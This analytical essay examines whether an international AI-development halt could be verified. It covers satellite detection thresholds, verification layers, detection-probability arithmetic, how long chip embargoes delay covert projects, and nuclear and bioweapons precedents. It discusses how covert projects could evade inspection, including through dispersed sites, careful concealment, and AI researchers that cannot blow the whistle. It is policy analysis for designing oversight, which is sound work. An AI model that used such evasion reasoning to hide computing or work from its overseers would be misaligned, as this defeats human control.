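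The sharpest change comes just below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

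False alarms also make searching harder. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, a search of 1,000 large data centres would produce about 10 false leads, which inspectors could check in a few weeks. A search of 30,000 smaller ones would produce about 300. A search of several million businesses would produce tens of thousands, too many for inspectors to check, so they would need a tip about where to look.

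A cluster just over MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is too small to find by satellite, so the agreement has to rely on purchase records and on people who know where the chips went.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as uncertain and don't give a probability. Better hardware will also fit the same computing power into smaller buildings, so satellites may later miss an amount of computing power that they could find today.

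A government could divide its stock among many small sites, but this would give inspectors more chances to find one. At the same rate of 1 MW for every 1,000 H100-equivalents, a single site with 500,000 would draw about 500 MW, whereas 500 sites with 1,000 each would draw about 1 MW apiece and be inconspicuous individually. If each small site had only a 1% chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance of inspectors finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%, and one is enough to expose the violation. The chances wouldn't actually be independent, because the sites would share managers, suppliers and methods of concealment, but adding sites would also increase the number of people who have to keep the secret.

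### What access adds

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but a state can close its airspace to them. Getting electricity records requires the power company's cooperation, and the records won't reveal a site that generates its own power. Vibration and noise sensors can help with underground sites, but only if someone already suspects a particular place and can put the sensors near it. Without an agreement, other countries therefore depend mostly on satellites and espionage. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally, which suggests that it doesn't consider the present ones adequate.

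An agreement could give inspectors access to more sites. It could also make a refusal informative, because if the rules give inspectors a right of entry, refusing them is itself a violation, whatever the site contains. But Koopmanschap and Barten found that two of the eight proposals they compared contain no measure for finding hidden chips. The proposals focus more on supervising chips whose location is already known.

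Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how supervision with access might work, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts about how to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

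1. Security features built into the chips record traces of what the chips have done, for confidential analysis.
2. Devices on the network cables, which both sides have vetted, intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work that the owner has declared.
3. Sensors measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors estimate from them how much computing a site has done, and rerun parts of the declared work on a trusted machine to see whether the account adds up.
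4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies collect their own evidence, including from informants and intercepted communications.

The three technical layers mostly watch chips that inspectors already know about. They still help against hidden projects, because a state that can't do secret work on its declared chips has to obtain and hide separate ones. The other three layers can reveal undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images below all six layers, as a useful supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on satellites much more, probably because their assumptions differ. Baker and colleagues want methods that work against a state determined to conceal its work, whereas the 10 MW threshold applies to undisguised sites.

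Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence are the layers of verification that would find a hidden site, but their performance is the hardest to predict. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A government that learns of a site through intelligence may be unable to prove it to others without revealing how it found out. All three layers would be available soon, however. The technical layers will probably be possible to circumvent until engineers have done much more development and testing, so an agreement signed now would have to rely heavily on the other three.

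Money seems a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the price of each new data centre.

### Combining several methods

Even mediocre detection methods can work well together if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that over two years of a covert site's operation, satellites and power records have a 50% chance of revealing it, supply records 40%, and informants 30%. These numbers are invented, since none of the sources gives measured ones. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance of detection is 79%.

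It is a strong assumption that the methods fail independently when a single government is trying to defeat them all. A state that disguises its building will probably also be careful about its purchases and choose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on someone being willing to talk, so all three may fail together if the staff are loyal or frightened enough.

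Suppose that half of all covert projects are careless and half are careful. The three methods have a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of detecting a careless project, and each has a 10% chance of detecting a careful one. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 30%, so someone who studied each method separately would notice no difference from the first example. But the chance that at least one method detects the project is now over 98% for a careless project and only 27% for a careful one, which averages 63% instead of 79%.

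The average may also be the wrong number for judging deterrence, because a government has some idea of how careful its own project would be. In the last section, a government that stood to gain 40 by cheating and lose 90 if caught was deterred only if the probability of detection was at least 31%. The average of 63% is well above that, but a government that knows its project would be in the careful half expects 27% and goes ahead, while those with careless projects are deterred. Most of the projects that exist would then be careful ones, and inspectors would find a smaller share of them than the average suggests.

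This affects which detection methods are worth funding. A fourth method that also had a 10% chance of detecting careful projects would raise the combined chance of detecting them from 27% to 34%. A method with a 40% chance would raise it to 56%, even if it added almost nothing against careless projects. Tests of verification should therefore use teams that try hard to hide something, and measure how often inspectors find them.

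The required standard of proof lowers the chance further. The AI Futures interval estimates what China could obtain without the United States getting *unambiguous* evidence. American analysts might well become suspicious long before they had such evidence, for example because a shipment doesn't match its paperwork or a group of engineers has stopped publishing. If members act only on proof, d is the chance of obtaining proof in time. If suspicion alone entitles them to an immediate inspection, the same clues may be enough to stop the project.

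## Could outsiders or small groups do it, and for how long would chip limits stop them?

A member state that cheats has to hide its chips from inspectors, while outsiders would start with few chips and couldn't buy more once the members controlled the factories.

Some outsiders and small groups could afford a larger training run than GPT-4's. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?*, matching the Apollo programme's peak share of the American economy would cost about $244 billion a year. Three years of that would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times what GPT-4 used. A country with a $500 billion economy that spent the same share for three years could buy about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An armed group with $1 billion could buy about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times what GPT-4 used. These figures assume that anyone can buy chips at the market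 price, which an agreement would try to prevent.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for states than for groups. The armed group's training run would take about 20,000 H100s and 20 MW. Most countries could supply that much power from the grid, but a group in hiding would need a power station or a cooperative utility. It would also have to hold the site for months.

### States outside the agreement

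MIRI argues that countries without large numbers of advanced chips couldn't train a leading model in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive price. Higher running costs would protect members' companies more than anyone's safety, since a government that wanted a decisive weapon would pay them. Non-members might also rent members' chips over the internet, so inspectors would have to check who is using members' data centres as well as what they are running.

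How well chip limits work depends on which countries stay out of the agreement. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to make the most advanced AI chips if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. But China already makes some notable AI chips. If it stayed out, an embargo would slow it down but not cut off its chip supply, and the estimates below for outsiders with few chips wouldn't apply to it.

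A non-member could also do damage before it succeeded in building dangerous AI. MIRI worries that if members discovered a foreign project and weren't sure they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race to build AI themselves.

### Companies and armed groups

An established AI company already has the chips, staff, methods and models it would need for a prohibited training run, so in a member state only the law and the inspectors could stop it. If it moved abroad to escape them, it could take its people and files but would have to leave most of its chips behind.

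In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes today's leading companies as generally law-abiding. He also considers academics and other researchers with few resources, who might break the rules out of conviction. If they make any progress, he expects it to come slowly through many people's small contributions, or from a new kind of method.

A reader commenting on MIRI's post about covert projects asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have a lot of money and are already interested in unusual technology, and governments have failed to defeat them for good. The reader expected a ban to leave many chips without a legal use and many AI researchers willing to defect. Superintelligence would also be very tempting if everyone else had stopped pursuing it.

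MIRI replied that the problem is real but similar to keeping other weapons of mass destruction from such groups. Its draft lets owners keep running today's models on monitored chips, so the chips would still have a legal market and owners would have less reason to sell them to criminals. Members would crack down on smuggling. Few people know how to build the most advanced AI, and social pressure and government efforts like those against terrorist recruitment would discourage them from joining a cartel.

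The reply is more convincing about people than about chips, because a legal market also gives smugglers chips to divert, just as the legal drug trade gives them prescription drugs. But a cartel would have to collect thousands of chips, run them in one or a few places, and keep foreign engineers working there for months, without a state's power to deter an attack. A rich group with scientific ambitions is a real possibility, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in the 1990s. A cartel, though, could probably do more with a stolen model than with one it trained itself.

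In its draft, MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress. In a post, MIRI gives a gut estimate that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, frontier methods would improve at about a third of the present rate. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they could run or adapt a model that somebody else had built.

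### Models that outsiders already have

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. Outsiders could still use these open-weight models as a starting point under a chip embargo. Scher (2026) puts the knowledge available from the open-source community at "perhaps several months behind the frontier", but this is an impression rather than a measurement, and the lag may differ between tasks.

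If the lag were six months, outsiders would hold models about as good as the leaders had six months before the agreement. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state or a well-funded group could use these models at once. The agreement would already be too late if those six months of progress included dangerous AI. If dangerous AI were still well beyond that point, outsiders would have to do the remaining work under the chip limits.

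One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A objects that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. The plan requires companies to publish research but keeps the weights of new models secret, partly because users can easily remove a model's safeguards. Outsiders would therefore be applying new methods to old models, which might take less computing power than training a model from scratch.

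The stock of powerful models also grows while governments negotiate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Many developers will keep their models' weights private, but a thief would need to steal only one model, and Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

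### How long the barrier lasts

Suppose dangerous AI requires R times the computing power that an actor has. If better methods divide the requirement by g each year, then after t years it is R/gᵗ times what the actor has. The barrier disappears when gᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R / ln g.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that dangerous AI would take one million H100-equivalents on the day the agreement begins.

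| Computing power available (H100-equivalents) | R | Years at g = 1.5 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 16, the limit in MIRI's draft | 62,500 | 27.2 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

At g = 3, taking away nine-tenths of an actor's chips delays it by only about two years. Slowing the improvement of methods achieves more. If research took two years to produce the gains it now produces in one, g would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and every barrier in that column would last twice as long.

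The actor's own stock of chips may also change. If it lost a fifth of its chips to wear each year and couldn't replace them, the barrier for R = 100 would last about 25 years instead of 11 at g = 1.5, and 5.3 years instead of 4.2 at g = 3. Wear therefore helps the members much more when methods improve slowly.

Better methods weaken the legal limits too. At g = 3, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run from the start of the agreement. MIRI's draft lets its technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the Council objects. But to offset this progress, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after a year and to one after two and a half years, which inspectors could hardly enforce.

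### Why the estimates of g disagree

Ho and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given capability level fell by about a factor of 3 each year. Their data cover pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Estimates from more recent models are much higher. Among models released from 2023 to 2025, the smallest amount of training compute that reached a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 16 a year using the median across score levels, and nearly 60 using a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year.

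These higher figures are uncertain. The results for individual score levels range from about 2 times a year to almost 30,000, and some levels depend on only two or three models. Leaving out Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which critics considered unusually wasteful, lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. Ho and colleagues later used a similar method, which they considered quite unreliable, and got a median of around 10, with a range from 2 to 400.

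The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The higher figures include gains from post-training, which teaches a model to reason at length or follow instructions. Some of those gains shift computing from training to use, because a reasoning model does more computing for each answer. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

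For an agreement, the most important difference is that the higher figures measure catching up with a model that already exists. Once a leading model exists, other developers know that its abilities are possible, and they can train smaller models on its answers. If the members really stopped, there would be no dangerous AI to copy. An outsider trying to go beyond the best existing model would have to discover the remaining methods itself, probably at a much lower g. Under Plan A, the licensed companies keep advancing and publishing, so outsiders could follow them, and a higher g would be a safer assumption.

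The rate of 1.5 roughly matches what one of Plan A's authors imagines for a covert project during a long global halt. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, he describes such a project making "an OOM or two" of progress in methods over about ten years. That is a factor of 10 to 100 in total, or 1.26 to 1.58 a year. His figure is an illustration, and nobody has observed an isolated project of this kind.

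### Would a shortage of chips slow research as well?

The formula treats chips and methods as separate. If researchers need large numbers of chips to improve their methods, an embargo would also lower g and stay effective for longer than estimated in the table.

The main evidence against this comes from Barnett, who studied how much computing power it took to develop the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026) reports that about half of the innovations took less than 8 H100-equivalents. MIRI's post, apparently drawing on the same research, says that about two-thirds took less than the computing power of 16 H100s, and concludes that the proposed chip controls would block only around a third of innovations, even if inspectors enforced them thoroughly.

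But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. Scher cites practitioners at AI companies who say this, and research by Gundlach and colleagues showing that several of the most consequential innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. Barnett's sample consists of ideas that made it into large models, so it leaves out those that looked good on a few chips and then failed. Suppose one promising idea in twenty works at full scale. A laboratory with few chips could find all twenty, but it would have trouble telling which one to use in its single large training run.

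*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI capability by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, in human working time. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Both this length and the computing power used to train AI grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on computing power also improves methods, so the growth rate of capability is proportional to that of computing power. If growth in computing power slowed by half, capability would then grow half as fast.

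They acknowledge that their experimental evidence is limited. The historical record doesn't show how methods would develop if computing power stopped growing, because computing power and capability rose together throughout. The model also assumes that software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, so it can't be evidence against that danger.

Chip limits probably slow research somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. MIRI wants to restrict research directly mainly because finding new ideas takes few chips.

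### Checking on researchers

Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to enforce or verify a ban on research. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, and five target declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's whole family, or run sting operations against researchers willing to join a secret project.

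He puts more trust in automated checks inside known companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only what looks like banned research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the company had shown the system everything and that nobody had tricked it. MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques for large training runs on monitored chips. Using an unlisted method would reveal that banned research had taken place, so a covert project couldn't use those chips to test its discoveries at scale, though it could still test them on its own chips.

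These methods can't reach every small group. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the world's clusters of about 8 H100-equivalents. He expects the law itself to prevent much of the research, since most people and investors avoid crimes that carry long sentences. He informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Progress might fall less than effort, because the people who carried on could be unusually able or have government support.

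The rules themselves are unfinished. MIRI admits that it has no good working definition of restricted research, and Scher's paper leaves the question open. To show what a vague rule would lead to, one critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a technique that supposedly makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but by the time the American regulator has raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it, so companies keep using it.

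This critic doubts that Plan A's regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. A twofold slowdown would extend the barrier from 4.2 years to 8.4 at g = 3 and R = 100. If progress fell to a third of its rate, as MIRI guesses it would without the top 500 researchers, the barrier would last 12.6 years. Scher's range would imply a barrier of at least several decades, but only if progress fell by the same factor as effort.

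### Could a covert project take more than ten years?

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert Chinese project with 1.5% of the country's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to start an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. That may seem surprisingly long, because in the AI Futures Project's story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, after only another year or two of work.

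The answer depends mostly on how many chips they have. About half of the story's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of that research capacity. With no improvement in methods, it would need 200 years to do what the whole field does in one. If methods improved by a factor of 1.5 each year (g = 1.5), it would need about 11 years. At g = 3 it would need about 5 years, and at g = 16 a little over 2.

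This estimate is much cruder than the project's own model, and it assumes that a covert project would have to repeat the whole field's work. Competing companies duplicate each other's research, so the real task might be smaller. With the median diversion of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the answer at g = 1.5 falls to about 8 years. So "more than a decade" seems reasonable if methods improve slowly and the hidden stock is small, but either assumption could be wrong. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

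Rodriguez and Cox report a related claim that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This matters under Plan A because the licensed companies would have stronger AI to defend against whatever the covert project produced. The claim is less reassuring if dangerous AI means a fixed level of capability, because a project can fall further behind every year and still reach that level.

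Another reader of the announcement thinks the approach relies too heavily on controlling data centres, because researchers might discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large clusters would not help in that case. The reader wants penalties for spreading research, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories.

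Plan A's defenders reply that the plan does slow the improvement of methods. Someone else in the discussion objected to the reader's proposal because if Chinese and American officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient method, and either could then run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news and hoped only for more time.

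One participant believes that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely on a few chips. Another, commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, points to the human brain, which he estimates does about as much computing as a single H100. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but the brain is still a reason to doubt that human-level intelligence needs a giant data centre. The reply he received, that chips don't spread to covert projects the way methods do, doesn't address this.

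The formula assumes steady improvement, so it can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose there is an invented 3% chance each year that someone finds a method 100 times more efficient and outsiders learn of it. At g = 1.5 and R = 100, the barrier would ordinarily last about 11 years, but there would be a 29% chance that it disappeared sooner. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the protection will run out eventually. Once academic-grade hardware is enough, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and countries that distrust each other could no longer rely on such a deal. It expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades.

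AI systems that do AI research could bring that date forward. A covert project now needs both chips and scarce experts, and a shortage of either can hold it back. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI will do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it. A project could then make copies of its AI researchers, which, unlike human experts, couldn't report it to the authorities or be arrested at a border. Whether g would rise sharply depends on how much the need to run experiments limits progress, which researchers still dispute. If each idea needs a long test on many chips, even thousands of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

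This makes the date of the agreement important. *Additional research for Plan A* says covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated the programming in AI research, and it favors starting well before then. MIRI also wants to start early. Members could try to keep research-capable models off ordinary chips, but Scher notes that nobody can yet reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. If a research-capable model had already leaked when the agreement began, inspectors would have to find almost every cluster that could run it, including many too small for satellites to detect.

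## What did earlier agreements and export controls achieve?

No government has yet enforced a treaty against dangerous AI, so estimates of how well one would work have to start from other technologies. Forecasters take a starting probability from a set of past cases, called a reference class. Most people begin with nuclear weapons, where a famous warning proved too pessimistic.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

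In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. Today there are nine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) credit a robust system of treaties and monitoring for the slower spread.

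The centre of that system is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In return they get help with nuclear energy and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. Argentina called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

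The other four nuclear states got their weapons outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, North Korea is the only country to have left, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But North Korea did much of the preparatory work while it was still a member.

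Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria also did secret nuclear work that broke their obligations as members. So at least five of more than 180 non-nuclear members cheated seriously, which is under 3%, and one of the five ended up with a bomb. The share that cheated is low partly because most members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. The one-in-five success rate is based on very few cases and leaves out any undiscovered cheats.

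We can't tell from any of this how much of the gap between nine and twenty is due to the treaty. Kennedy's figures may have been too high, since forecasters of the time tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, and many of those didn't want one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Bombs were also expensive and difficult to make.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a count by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu of 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect. Treaty membership was associated with less proliferation in six of them, and the other seven had mixed results or showed no significant relationship.

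Even a strong relationship could be misleading, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and each has a 1% chance of building them, while 20 are interested and each has a 30% chance. All 80 uninterested countries and 5 of the interested ones join a treaty, which changes nobody's behaviour. The average chance is then 2.7% among members and 30% among non-members. The treaty appears to cut the risk by a factor of eleven, but the whole difference is a selection effect, meaning that the countries that joined already differed from those that didn't.

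Researchers can't solve this problem by asking governments what they wanted. CSIS points out that some governments never wanted the bomb, some wanted it but signed the treaty under pressure, and some came to power after a predecessor had signed and found leaving too risky. The treaty restrained the second and third groups, but governments in all three have a reason to say they never wanted the bomb.

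In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high compliance rates may only mean that states sign treaties that require little change. A treaty that requires a large change gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. MIRI's draft would require a very large change from the United States and China, so compliance rates from less demanding treaties would overstate its prospects.

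A later dispute concerned an obligation under International Monetary Fund rules not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found fewer restrictions among governments that accepted the obligation than among others. In 2005 Jana von Stein modelled the decision to accept it and concluded that most of the difference existed before governments accepted. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing governments that accepted with similar ones that hadn't, and still found an effect. The researchers reached different answers about a single, well-documented obligation because they corrected for selection differently.

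Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) applied the matching approach to the NPT. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then paired members with non-members in similar circumstances. The estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, almost a sixfold difference. Members were also less likely to acquire the weapons.

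CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it establishes a cause. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb will hide that intention, which is what researchers most need to know. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. A smaller one could still account for much of the sixfold gap. CSIS suspects that nobody will settle the question, because no one assigned membership at random and there is no second history to compare with ours.

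Comparing members with non-members may also understate the treaty's effect, because it leaves out the effect on non-members. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict their sales, which made a bomb harder to build for countries outside the treaty too. A non-member may also have decided against building a bomb because its neighbours had joined. The comparison would miss even more of the effect of an AI agreement whose members deliberately withheld chips from outsiders.

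Treaties in general seem to have a worse record. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 best. Only trade and finance treaties consistently worked, and enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could change that might make the others more effective. *Our WMD treaties are working* gives a more favourable assessment of treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The two conclusions could both be correct, because a weapons treaty can cut off the supply of something offenders need, which a human rights treaty can't do.

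### How well did intelligence services judge secret programmes?

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American intelligence assessments of 16 suspected nuclear programmes, from wartime Germany's to Iraq's half a century later. The United States overestimated nine of them, according to Koch in *Weapons grade*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that preceded a 2014 article by Montgomery and Adam Mount, also covers 16 states and finds that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct judgements. It attributes the overestimates mainly to existing government policy, which analysts' conclusions tended to follow. The best-known false alarm, over Iraq in 2003, helped to start the Iraq War.

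Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German assessments from the Cold War and reports nearly the opposite in Good Authority. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

The studies probably conflict largely because they counted different things. Montgomery started with countries under suspicion, which leaves out countries that analysts correctly dismissed. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, and an intelligence service can be right many times just by repeating that a country without a programme has none. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 assessments concern a country with a secret project. An analyst who always answers "no project" is right 95% of the time but detects none of the projects.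 An accuracy of 90% therefore can't be used as the detection probability, which is the share of existing secret projects that are detected.

Later evidence can also show that an apparent false alarm was a correct warning. Koch's 2010 article treats American claims about a North Korean uranium programme as dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

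Analysts had the most trouble predicting timing. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* traces British assessments of India. In 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, an estimate that was too early. In 1969 the committee judged that India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years. It promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, but added that India could probably conceal preparations for only a demonstration. In December 1973 it correctly wrote that India could make a simple device and might develop "peaceful" nuclear explosives. India exploded such a device five months later, and the British government had no specific warning.

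American intelligence was more clearly wrong about the Soviet test of August 1949. Six weeks before the test, it estimated that one was at least two years away, according to the Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group. For AI, a two-year error could be longer than the period in which an agreement's members might still stop a project.

Inspections seem to have improved intelligence. Bollfrass found that intelligence was better where inspection was stricter, even where inspectors checked only the accounts of declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. This comparison may also have a selection effect, since a government with nothing to hide accepts strict inspection more readily. Analysts also studied the restrictions that a government wouldn't accept for clues about which options it wanted to keep. In 1963, British analysts concluded from India's reluctance to accept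 foreign safeguards that it was considering weapons as a possibility.

He also found that assessments were worse for large, complex programmes and for those that relied on imports. The second finding is surprising, because shipments leave records. British and American intelligence services watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buying equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Efforts to trace chips through sales records will probably run into similar problems.

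Inspectors missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991 because they checked the sites Iraq had declared while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog observe that detection usually improved in bursts after such crises. They also explain that monitors have concentrated on plutonium and enriched uranium because making these materials takes large plants and often releases detectable traces, whereas a few people can design and assemble the weapon in a small laboratory.

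Governments didn't always act even when they learned of a programme in time. CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* notes that once the programmes of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan were fully under way, American policymakers concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong way to block them. In the deterrence formula, d (the chance of detection) may have been high in these cases while q (the chance of a penalty after detection) was low.

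### One weapons ban without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, began to expand its own programme at about the time it signed. It hid the work behind a network of civilian institutes, where tens of thousands of people eventually worked. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could go in to check. Outsiders learned the programme's real size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

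The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, cheated on a vast scale for well over a decade, until an insider exposed it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected later, said he had believed that the Americans were still developing biological weapons too, although they had stopped in 1969. An inspectorate might have exposed the Soviet work and corrected that belief.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent staff of inspectors. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Most of it belonged to the United States and Russia, which had agreed to destroy most of their stocks before the convention existed, so the destruction can't be credited to inspection alone.

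The convention's record on undeclared weapons is weaker. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. In 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

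The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ in more than inspection. Chemical arsenals fill warehouses, whereas a biological programme can be hidden in a vaccine factory. The chemical convention also came into force after the Cold War. The difference in the conventions' results is therefore consistent with a large effect of verification, but we can't use it to measure that effect.

### What did private groups and smugglers manage?

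Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had a lot of money, university-trained scientists and its own buildings. It tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons but is not known to have harmed anyone with either. It also made sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly.

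Sarin had been known since the 1930s, and the sect needed only a modest quantity to kill. The sect failed when it had to handle living organisms or run an industrial process. Police had found chemical traces of sarin near the sect's compound months before the subway attack but raided it only two days after the attack, so detection was not their main obstacle.

Khan's network had much better access to technology. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European uranium company. He took centrifuge designs from there and then led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Later he sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. He ran a state laboratory, so he was never an entirely private actor, and how much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales remains disputed.

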